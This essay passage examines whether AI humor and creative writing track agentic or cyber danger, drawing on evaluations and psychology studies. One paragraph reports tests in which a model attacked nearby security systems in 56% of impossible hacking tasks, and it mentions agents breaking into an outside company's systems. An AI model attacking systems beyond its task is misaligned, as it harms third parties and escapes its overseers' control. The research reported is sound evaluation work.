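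Part of the jump may come from changes to the test. METR notes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with a new set of tasks, that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Task lengths are also least certain for the longest tasks. The update has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's margins of error are very wide, so "about 12 hours" is a rough figure. METR doesn't test every model, and it publishes some scores only after a long delay.

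A long time horizon is dangerous only when combined with another ability. On its own, it might just mean that a model can fix bugs for a bank, doing work that would take a person 12 hours. OpenAI treats "long-range autonomy" this way. It sets no separate threshold for it, and describes it as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through many steps without human direction.

### What a Critical cyber result looks like

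OpenAI reported such a combination on September 1, 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that led the company to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level.

One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but such a score can be misleading because the published flaws may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choosing much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text to do it. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

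Security experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands outside it. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI obtained the benchmark results with a version of Astra meant for approved security work, not the one most customers get. It released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

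Evaluators also test what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI recreated the situation by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placing security systems nearby that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it was the better hacker, so judging how dangerous it was would require measuring both its hacking ability and its behavior.

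### How good the jokes, poems and stories are

Evaluators test creative skill much less systematically. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) point out that AI researchers usually grade models as if they were sitting an exam, with right and wrong answers. These researchers measure both the benefits and the harms of a model's intelligence, but for cultural output such as stories, songs and jokes, they look almost entirely for harm. Humor has no counterpart to the time horizon, and the evidence comes from separate experiments that used different models, judges and human competitors.

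The most informative experiments are blind, meaning the judges do not know whether a person or a machine produced the work. In 2024 the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz published two blind comparisons of jokes. In one, members of the public and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered the same humorous prompts. In the other, ChatGPT wrote headlines in the style of the satirical magazine *The Onion*, and judges rated them alongside headlines by the magazine's professional writers. The judges found ChatGPT as funny as the humans or funnier in every task. Both studies tested only short written jokes, though, and skill at those may not carry over to conversation.

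*The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest sets a higher standard. Readers compete to write the funniest line for a cartoon, and Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions. They found that GPT-4 and Claude, both more advanced than GPT-3.5, still could not match the top human contestants. The two results are compatible because beating an average person at jokes is easier than beating the best of thousands of entries.

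Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a similar test of poetry in 2024. They asked non-expert readers to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI. If so, the ratings reflect what non-experts enjoy on first reading, and a critic might prefer the human poems.

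Readers gave lower ratings to poems when the researchers said an AI had written them. A person's reaction to a poem labeled as AI work is therefore a poor guide to the poem's quality.

Whether readers prefer fiction by humans or by AI has depended on who the readers are and how researchers prepared the model. In a 2025 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers trained in graduate writing programs and three chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) write passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. When the models worked from written instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, and the experts preferred its passages. Someone who has tried only the standard chatbot could therefore underestimate how well the same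 technology can write.

All of these experiments used old models, and newer ones may well write better. Kommers and Holtzman think it is increasingly unclear whether the typical reader still prefers human fiction, and they note that an AI-generated country song has topped a Billboard chart.

### Whether creative and agentic skill rise together

The frameworks leave out humor, but how well a model writes jokes could still indicate how dangerous it is if the funniest models were also the best at hacking.

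Donahue compared METR's time horizons with a combined score of general capability and found that the two were very closely related across 14 recent models (an R² of 0.977, where 1 would mean that the general score predicted the horizon perfectly). This suggests that many abilities improve together. But his analysis did not include ratings of jokes, poems or stories, so it cannot show whether creative skill improves along with them.

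Even a strong correlation between creative ratings and time horizons could be misleading, because developers improve many things at once, so almost any two abilities will appear linked across models from different years. A better test would collect blind creative ratings and time horizons for the same models, then compare models released at about the same time. If the funnier models also had longer horizons, humor would be a useful sign of agentic capability.

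The older results give some reason for doubt. GPT-3.5 was already as funny as ordinary people in Gorenz and Schwarz's blind comparison, but METR put its time horizon at under a minute. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, more than 700 times as long. Someone who took jokes as a warning sign could have been alarmed by GPT-3.5, which could do very little alone, and might then have missed most of the growth in agentic capability, because a model that already amuses people has little room to surprise them with its jokes. Humor could correlate with agentic capability across the whole history of language models and still be useless for telling when a model nears a threshold.

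Some programs can entertain people but do little else. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that won some of Jones and Bergen's Turing test games, cannot write code. Kommers and Holtzman describe a newer example, Neuro-sama, an AI character who appears in videos as an animated teenage girl. Viewers pay to influence what she does next, and her channel was for a time the most popular on the streaming site Twitch, with 165,268 paying subscribers. She succeeds by amusing people, which doesn't require the ability to hack a computer or plan a research project.

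The opposite case is a narrow scientific model that Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022. They used AI to look for new medicines, and the model normally avoided toxic molecules until they reversed it to generate them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target, including the nerve agent VX. Making any of them would still have required chemicals, equipment and skill. The model could not tell a joke, write a poem or chat, so a person looking for signs of danger in humanlike skills would have found none.

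### When conversation is the hazard

Conversation is the main exception to the mismatch claim, because a model that talks well can do harm by talking. It might change what people believe, trick them into giving up a password, or lead them to depend on it.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, and harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new evaluations of this ability, which involve human participants. Google DeepMind still describes its research on manipulation as early. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other threats and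 society could defend itself.

By contrast, OpenAI stopped rating its models' persuasive ability in April 2025, by which time recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the earlier rules, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. Persuasion may have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, since opinions usually shift gradually and people can change them back.

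The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects this argument. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from testing for it. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the argument. Its reply called the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research topic.

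OpenAI still includes harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about how it meets its legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework also mentions successful social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) as part of long-range autonomy. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, but it expects developers of highly trusted AI systems to look for evidence that those systems do not tend to deceive or manipulate users.

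Experiments show that the concern is reasonable. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change people's views on 707 British political issues, in three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants. Conversation moved opinions roughly 40% to 50% further than a fixed message written by the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect.

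The most persuasive models changed people's minds mainly by filling their arguments with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model can therefore be dangerous in conversation without the warmth or wit that people look for in a Turing test. The participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to discuss politics, so people might be harder to persuade in ordinary life, where they can ignore the model.

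None of the three companies has a threshold for emotional dependence, though many people already use AI for company. Kommers and Holtzman cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 73% said they had used an AI companion, meaning a chatbot built for companionship or amusement, and just over half used one at least a few times a month. The most common reason, given by 30%, was entertainment. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, a third of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

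These figures measure use, most of which may be harmless. But if a companion did make people lonelier or more dependent, its humor and charm would be part of the cause, because they would keep people coming back. It would therefore make sense to judge the risk of this kind of harm by how engaging an AI is, although the harm might build up too slowly to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

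## Why humanlike skill might stand in for danger

Almost anyone can tell whether a joke is funny, but few people would know how worried to be by a report that a model had escaped a browser's sandbox. That difference alone might lead people to judge an AI's danger by its humor. Researchers have described several habits of thought that could produce this error, and each implies a prediction that an experiment could refute. People who judge a machine by its conversation may instead be reasoning sensibly from the evidence they can see.

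### Answering an easier question

People who face a difficult question sometimes answer an easier one instead, without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). Kahneman gives an example in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002). Someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly.

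People could make this substitution when they judge AI. For example, someone might wonder how dangerous a new model is, when a good answer would depend on hacking tests they cannot interpret. But they have just read the model's weak puns and immediately got the impression that it is not very clever. They mistake that impression for an answer about danger and report it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea in 1973 with a description of Tom W., an invented graduate student who was orderly, fond of corny puns and uninterested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. They knew the description came from unreliable personality tests, so they should have relied mostly on the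 size of the fields. Kahneman and Tversky had written the description to fit the smaller fields best, so the rankings by size and by resemblance were negatively correlated (−0.65). The third group's rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97).

A similar experiment could test the danger claim. Researchers would choose ten models so that the funniest were the worst at hacking, and show participants each model's jokes and hacking results. One group would rank the models by humor, and another by how much damage they could do to a hospital's computers. If the second group's rankings followed humor, that would be strong evidence that people were substituting humor for danger. If they followed the hacking results, substitution would be the wrong explanation, at least for people who are shown such results.

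The question has to name a specific harm because participants may otherwise interpret "dangerous" in their own way. Kahneman considers this kind of objection and grants that people may reasonably treat a question about who will win a basketball game as one about which team is stronger, but he doubts that educated people think probability means resemblance. "Dangerous" is vaguer than "probable", though. Someone may take it to mean "able to fool people", in which case they are right to judge the model by its conversation.

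The theory also doesn't specify which easier question people answer. They might judge how clever the model seems, in which case good jokes would make it look more dangerous. Or they might consult their feelings. Kahneman describes work by Slovic and colleagues on how people use an immediate good or bad feeling to judge complex matters such as the benefits and drawbacks of a technology. A model that makes people laugh would then seem safer. The two effects could cancel out in an experiment that recorded only danger ratings, so researchers would also need to ask how clever and how likable the model seemed.

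### Treating the machine as a person

Jokes might also lead people to think of the machine as a kind of person. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out a widely cited theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. According to the review *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, the theory holds that people infer what a nonhuman thing is like inside much as they would with another person, starting from what they know about themselves and other humans.

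Epley and colleagues predict that people will anthropomorphize something more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to deal with the thing effectively, and when they lack social connection. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* describes the desire to deal with something effectively as a need to understand, predict and control it, which makes people more likely to explain puzzling behavior by human intentions.

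A chatbot's jokes can remind users of people who joke the same way, and users may then assume the chatbot is like those people in other ways. Someone who pictures it as a harmless, funny colleague may not think to ask whether it can hack into a bank.

There is some evidence that humanlike skill can make AI seem humanlike. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, lists playful humor and creative performance comparable to a human's among the features that encourage children to see chatbots as humanlike. But a child who sees a chatbot as humanlike may find it either friendly or frightening.

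The other two conditions suggest a test of the theory. If anthropomorphism explains how jokes affect perceived danger, the effect should be larger among lonely people and people who need to predict what the model will do. It should shrink when the same jokes appear on a plain printout instead of in a chat with a named character. If the effect were the same size in all these cases, anthropomorphism would probably not be the cause.

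Thinking of AI in human terms can also exaggerate its danger. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that people who fear AI as a special kind of threat credit it with "super" versions of traits they see in themselves, such as intentionality and self-awareness. He shares more ordinary fears, such as drones killing more efficiently or software misreading X-rays. He objects to inferring a vague superhuman quality from a measurable skill. In his view, a program that looks many moves ahead in the game of Go does not show that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, because by that standard a printed bus schedule is smarter than anyone who cannot memorize it. His criticism does not apply to OpenAI's threshold for cyberattack, which does not depend on whether a model is aware of anything.

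People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an ability because a machine does not show it in a recognizably human way, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "anthropocentric bias". The paper also distinguishes an underlying ability from performance on one occasion. A child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstood the question, and a model may do badly because of how the user worded the request. Someone who dismisses a chatbot after a few weak puns might have gotten better ones with different instructions, and still would not know how well it can hack.

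### From fluent language to thought

Among humans, good conversation is evidence of thought. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that everyday remarks draw on the speaker's knowledge, reasoning and goals. For example, someone who tells a 15-year-old that he can't go to a bar has applied a rule to a case. People get used to inferring thought from language, then do the same with machines. Mahowald and colleagues call this inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy and attribute it partly to the popularity of the Turing test.

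"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes two kinds of skill with language. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" and not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. In the brain, language is separate from these other abilities. Scans show that the brain's language areas respond when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or work through computer code. Some people who have lost almost all their language to brain damage can still play chess.

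Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to GPT-4 had close to human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. A reader who noticed only the models' fluent sentences would therefore have overestimated what they could do.

The person with the weak puns reasons in the other direction, from poor language to poor thought. That inference can also fail, as it does for the chess players who cannot speak and the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents.

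Researchers could test whether fluency drives people's judgments by writing four versions of a transcript, combining smooth or clumsy language with good or bad reasoning. If ratings of the machine's capability depended on the reasoning but not the language, the fallacy could not explain how people judge AI. Fluency isn't necessary for a high rating, since AlphaZero scored above ChatGPT for perceived agency in Ladak and colleagues' survey.

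### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

Most people find it easier to make a simple joke than to hack a browser, so someone might conclude that a machine that can't make a simple joke can't hack a browser either. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this kind of reasoning human projection.

In their model, a person assumes that an agent has a single level of ability and that each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Standardized tests rest on the same assumptions. The possible mistake lies in how the person estimates a task's difficulty for an AI:

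perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person correctly judges how hard a task is for the AI. If λ is 1, they assume the task is as hard for the AI as it is for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and defined each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. The researchers then asked 911 participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and asked another 222 the same about a randomly chosen person.

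Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right but only 65% of the hardest. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, they lowered their estimate by about three points for ChatGPT and nearly seven for a person. When they learned how ChatGPT had done on one question, they lost more confidence if it had failed an easy question than a hard one, and gained more if it had answered a hard question correctly than an easy one.

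A field experiment found a similar pattern with parenting advice. Current and expecting parents saw useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that is usually accurate. Some saw mistakes a reasonable person might make, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second.

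Projection would explain why bad jokes reassure people, but not why anyone would ignore a successful hack. Breaking into a well-protected browser is very hard for humans, so people who project human difficulty onto a model should be much more impressed when it does that than when it tells a good joke. If people who heard about both took more notice of the joke, projection would be the wrong explanation.

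It also matters how far people generalize from one ability to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the "human generalization function", the way people use a model's answer to one question to predict its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

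For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates. It predicted that a correct answer about a TV sitcom would not affect beliefs about arithmetic, but that a wrong answer to a basic question about color would lower expectations for a complex chemistry question. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

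These results cast some doubt on the danger claim. If people don't infer an AI's arithmetic ability from its answer to a question about a sitcom, they may not infer its hacking ability from a pun either. However, every question in the study had a single correct answer, so it could not test joke-telling.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model got right. GPT-4 scored best for a user who would rely on a model at any confidence above 50%, but worst for a user who required 99%, because people became overconfident in it. Scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. In a separate test, participants were better at predicting other people's answers than a language model's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports this as the study's finding, although the comparison covered only two tasks and 15 human test-takers.

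People seem to generalize more widely from longer experience with an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. A participant who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. A long, witty conversation might therefore raise someone's opinion of a model's other abilities even if a single joke would not.

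Another recent experiment found little sign that projection affects what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool that drew diagrams. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of errors mattered more. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five in ten.

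Anthis and colleagues did find that easy errors affected questionnaire answers about how useful participants expected AI to be, so projection may affect opinions more than choices. They suggest that people can accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is clear enough. People rely without hesitation on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but cannot talk.

These experiments measured how well people expected an AI to perform or whether they would use it, not whether they thought it was dangerous.

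### What one bad joke should change

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the possible error. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance, a probability of 0.5, that an agent is highly capable. Suppose also that highly capable humans tell a good joke 70% of the time and less capable humans 30% of the time. The agent then tells a bad joke. Capable humans do this 30% of the time and less capable ones 70%, so:

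P(capable | bad joke) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

After one bad joke, the person lowers their estimate that the agent is capable from 0.5 to 0.3. This is correct if the agent is human. But if joke quality is unrelated to capability in AI, capable and less capable models tell bad jokes equally often, and the estimate should stay at 0.5. The person did the arithmetic correctly but used probabilities that apply to humans.

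Real people might revise their estimate less than this. Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their beliefs at roughly half the rate that probability theory prescribes. Revising half as much here would leave the estimate at 0.4, which is still too low if the joke carries no information.

The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates.

| Good jokes from capable agents | Good jokes from less capable agents | Estimate after a bad joke | Estimate after a good joke |
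|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The last row represents a time when nearly every model jokes well, so a good joke is almost no evidence of capability. A bad joke would still be informative, but rare.

The estimate so far is of capability, and a further step is needed to link capability to danger. Suppose the person thinks 20% of highly capable agents could cause serious harm, but only 2% of less capable ones. After hearing the bad joke, they would lower their estimate of the danger from 11% to about 7%. Someone who thought danger depended entirely on who controls the machine would not change their estimate at all, even if the joke convinced them the machine was stupid.

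### The case for judging by conversation

For much of the history of language models, a reader who knew nothing about AI could have roughly ranked them by general ability from their writing alone. Mahowald and colleagues show how five models continued the phrase "The meaning of life is". A simple statistical model trained on *Moby Dick* and an early neural network both produced ungrammatical nonsense. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that did not quite make sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote answers that could have come from a person.

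Conversation was a fair proxy while language and general ability improved together, but it became less useful as models' language approached human level. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 answers both read well, so a reader could learn little from them about how much the models differed in other abilities.

On this account, people who still judge AI by conversation are reasoning soundly from out-of-date evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux partly agree, arguing that projection can arise when people know little about what is hard for an AI and so fall back on what is hard for humans. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment also revised their beliefs in the right direction, though too slowly.

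It may even be reasonable to carry beliefs about an AI's ability from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task, because an AI's accuracy can vary so much between tasks. But if many abilities improve together, as Donahue's comparison suggests, an AI's performance on one task is useful evidence of how well it will do on another.

One of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments is harder to explain as sensible reasoning. They asked 117 participants to choose 60 times whether a human or an AI should solve a mathematics problem, and told them after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was better than humans at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones. For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34% of this group ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented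 it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did. The name and typing effect gave no information about which problems the AI could solve, yet they seem to have made it harder for people to learn from the results.

### Telling the accounts apart

Kahneman compares mental shortcuts to the way people judge how far away a mountain is. A blurred outline is usually a good sign of distance, but on a hazy day it makes mountains look farther away than they are. People can see the haze but still mostly fail to allow for it.

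Humor could be a similar cue, useful among humans but misleading with AI. The accounts differ over what people do once they know the cue is misleading. To test this, researchers could use examples to teach participants that joke quality and hacking ability are unrelated in a set of AI models, and check that they understood. Later, they would show participants a bad joke from one of those models and ask how capable it was of hacking. With the numbers in the worked example, people who reason sensibly from what they know would stay at 0.5, while people who use humor as an automatic shortcut would drop toward 0.3 despite knowing better. The delay matters because, according to Kahneman, people correct or abandon their answer when they notice that they have answered the wrong question.

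Researchers could also distract some participants, for example by having them remember a string of digits while they judge the models. Distraction impairs deliberate reasoning, but substitution takes little effort. If participants are substituting an easier question and judging danger by how funny the models are, the jokes should influence them at least as much when they are distracted. If they are carefully weighing the jokes as evidence, distraction should make their judgments less consistent.

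In a third experiment, participants would read the jokes along with a plain statement that the model had broken into 18 of 20 well-protected systems. People who had relied on jokes only because they lacked better evidence should then mostly ignore them. If a bad joke still made the model seem much less dangerous, a lack of better evidence could not fully explain why people rely on jokes.

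## Experiments that show people AI art, writing and video

Researchers have come closest to testing the danger claim with experiments on creative work by AI. In many of them, all participants see the same work, but only some learn that an AI made it. Any difference between the groups must come from their beliefs about who made the work, or from chance. Researchers can use this method to study how people react to learning that a machine has done something creative, but they must also vary the quality of the work to test whether better work makes AI seem more threatening.

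Psychologists often compare results from different scales using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Negative emotions and perceived threat

Less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Does ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with a text attributed to the chatbot. People who saw what ChatGPT could do with language reported more negative emotions than a control group. Those with stronger negative emotions were more likely to see the chatbot as a realistic threat and an identity threat. These threats concerned safety, jobs, inequality and human uniqueness.

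*The emotional impact of generative AI* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2025; online 2024) reported three studies with 410 participants in total. It is the published version of the ChatGPT preprint, extended to AI music and images, so the two papers are not separate evidence. Generative AI again provoked more negative emotions, which were associated with a sense of threat from AI technologies as a whole.

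*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) cites the music and image studies as evidence that AI work increases the perception of AI as a threat to human identity. However, the abstract of the published paper reports only that AI raised negative emotions and that negative emotions were associated with threat, which does not establish that AI raised threat. People who were already gloomier about AI will probably score high on both negative emotion and threat, so the two scores would be correlated even if the AI label changed only the emotions.

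### Nine seconds of basketball

The team's next experiment shows that this can happen. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Half were told that an AI had generated it, and half that a professional video maker had filmed it. Within each half, some people saw a flawless video, which was the same for both halves, and others saw a faulty one. The faulty AI video showed the ball passing through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the faulty human video was shaky and pixelated.

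Participants rated their emotions and then the two kinds of threat, all on seven-point scales. The AI label raised average negative emotions from 1.88 to 2.65 (d ≈ 0.9) and identity threat from 3.53 to 4.20 (d ≈ 0.5). Realistic threat was only slightly higher with the AI label (d ≈ 0.2), and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, people with stronger negative emotions tended to report more realistic threat (a correlation of 0.37).

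Whether the video contained errors made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. Gabbiadini and colleagues had considered that obvious mistakes might make AI seem less competent and so less threatening, which is also how someone might conclude from a chatbot's weak puns that it is harmless. But the test was weak, because it used a single impossible shot and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. For negative emotions, the interaction between label and errors came close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.065), so a larger study might find that errors matter more for one label than for the other.

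The paper's discussion also describes the AI label as making people more anxious about dealing with AI and less willing to use it, but the groups did not differ reliably on either measure. The claim rests on a statistical model in which the label raises negative emotions, negative emotions are associated with anxiety, and anxiety is associated with lower intentions to use AI. The researchers acknowledge that the data cannot show which feeling came first, because participants answered all of these questions in one sitting.

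Two features of the design may have exaggerated the label's effect. The researchers asked participants what emotions they felt from "knowing that the video you have just seen was created by" an AI or a video maker, and told them to ignore their feelings about the video itself. This drew attention to the label just before the questions about threat. The researchers also removed 37 of the 175 people who had completed enough of the survey, because they answered incorrectly when asked who had made the video. If people who were relaxed about AI paid less attention to the label, removing them would leave a more worried group.

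### The Lovelace effect

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel ran a larger experiment to test the Lovelace effect, named after Ada Lovelace, who had denied that a machine could originate anything. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2024) use the term for situations in which users perceive a computer's behavior as original and creative. Henrickson and Natale (2022) explain that the setting encourages this perception. For example, a frame around a painting by the robot Ai-Da prompts viewers to think of the painting as art and the robot as an artist.

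Malecki and colleagues broadened the idea. They reasoned that people regard art as a peak of human achievement and tend to treat computers socially when computers do human things. Seeing AI art might therefore lead people to credit AI in general with more of a mind, accept it as an artist, and see it as a threat to human jobs and identity. They compared this to Deep Blue's chess victory, which changed people's ideas of how intelligent computers were.

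The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and registered their plan in advance. Of the 470 people in the final sample, 157 saw a picture labeled as the work of generative AI, 159 saw one credited to an invented human artist, Mika J. Baker, and 154 saw no picture. Those shown a picture saw one of three made by users of the image generator Midjourney: a portrait of a woman in the street, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

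| Measure | AI label | Human label | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of the picture | 4.32 | 4.93 | – |
| Perceived agency of AI | 2.70 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Perceived experience of AI | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| Realistic threat | 4.59 | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| Identity threat | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Acceptance of AI as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Favorable view of careers in art | 5.63 | 5.89 | 5.47 |

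The AI label made people appreciate the picture less (d = 0.47) but had no reliable effect on anything else. Compared with the human label, it had little effect on realistic threat (d = 0.07), and its effect on identity threat was in the opposite direction from the prediction (d = 0.01). Perceived agency (d = 0.19) and perceived experience (d = 0.10) were slightly lower with the AI label, also contrary to the prediction. The differences from the group that saw no picture were just as small. Acceptance of AI as an artist, the measure closest to Natale and Henrickson's original idea, moved in the predicted direction, but the difference could be due to chance.

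Malecki and colleagues found that, among people who saw the AI label, those who liked the picture more were much more willing to accept AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49) and credited it with slightly more experience (0.18). These people also reported less realistic threat, although the researchers had expected them to feel more threatened. The paper's text gives this correlation as −0.25 and its table as −0.28, but either way, liking accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in threat. Liking and threat showed no such link among people who thought a human had made the picture.

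The researchers suggest that participants may have seen art as a useful and fairly harmless application of AI, or thought of the AI as a tool because a person writes the instructions. The causation could also be reversed, with people who already feared for jobs disliking the picture because an AI had made it. An experiment on the bias against AI art suggests that this happens.

### Why people mark down AI art

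In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 participants and found that people liked the same artwork less when they thought an AI had made it. Participants also judged the work less creative and felt less awe. The bias was stronger among people who believed more strongly that creativity is unique to humans. According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, Alwin de Rooij later combined nearly 200 effect sizes from various studies and found that people respond less favorably to an image when they know it is AI-generated. Knowing this also changed how they saw the image's color and brightness.

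A UBC News press release announced the first of these findings under the headline *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023). Millet and colleagues argue that AI art threatens the belief that humans are special, and that people rate it lower to protect that belief. This is their interpretation, since they measured creativity ratings, awe and beliefs about human uniqueness, but not threat.

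Another possible explanation is that people think, as Geoffrey Jefferson did, that a poem or painting matters because of the feeling behind it. *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2023) proposes, based on two experiments, that people value AI art less because they credit AI with less of a mind. People may also care about effort. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, told 60 Chinese participants about a fictional AI called SuperPainter that spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. The participants rated its supposed paintings as more creative and more beautiful than an ordinary AI's, but less so than those labelled as human. They did not like SuperPainter's paintings any more than the ordinary AI's.

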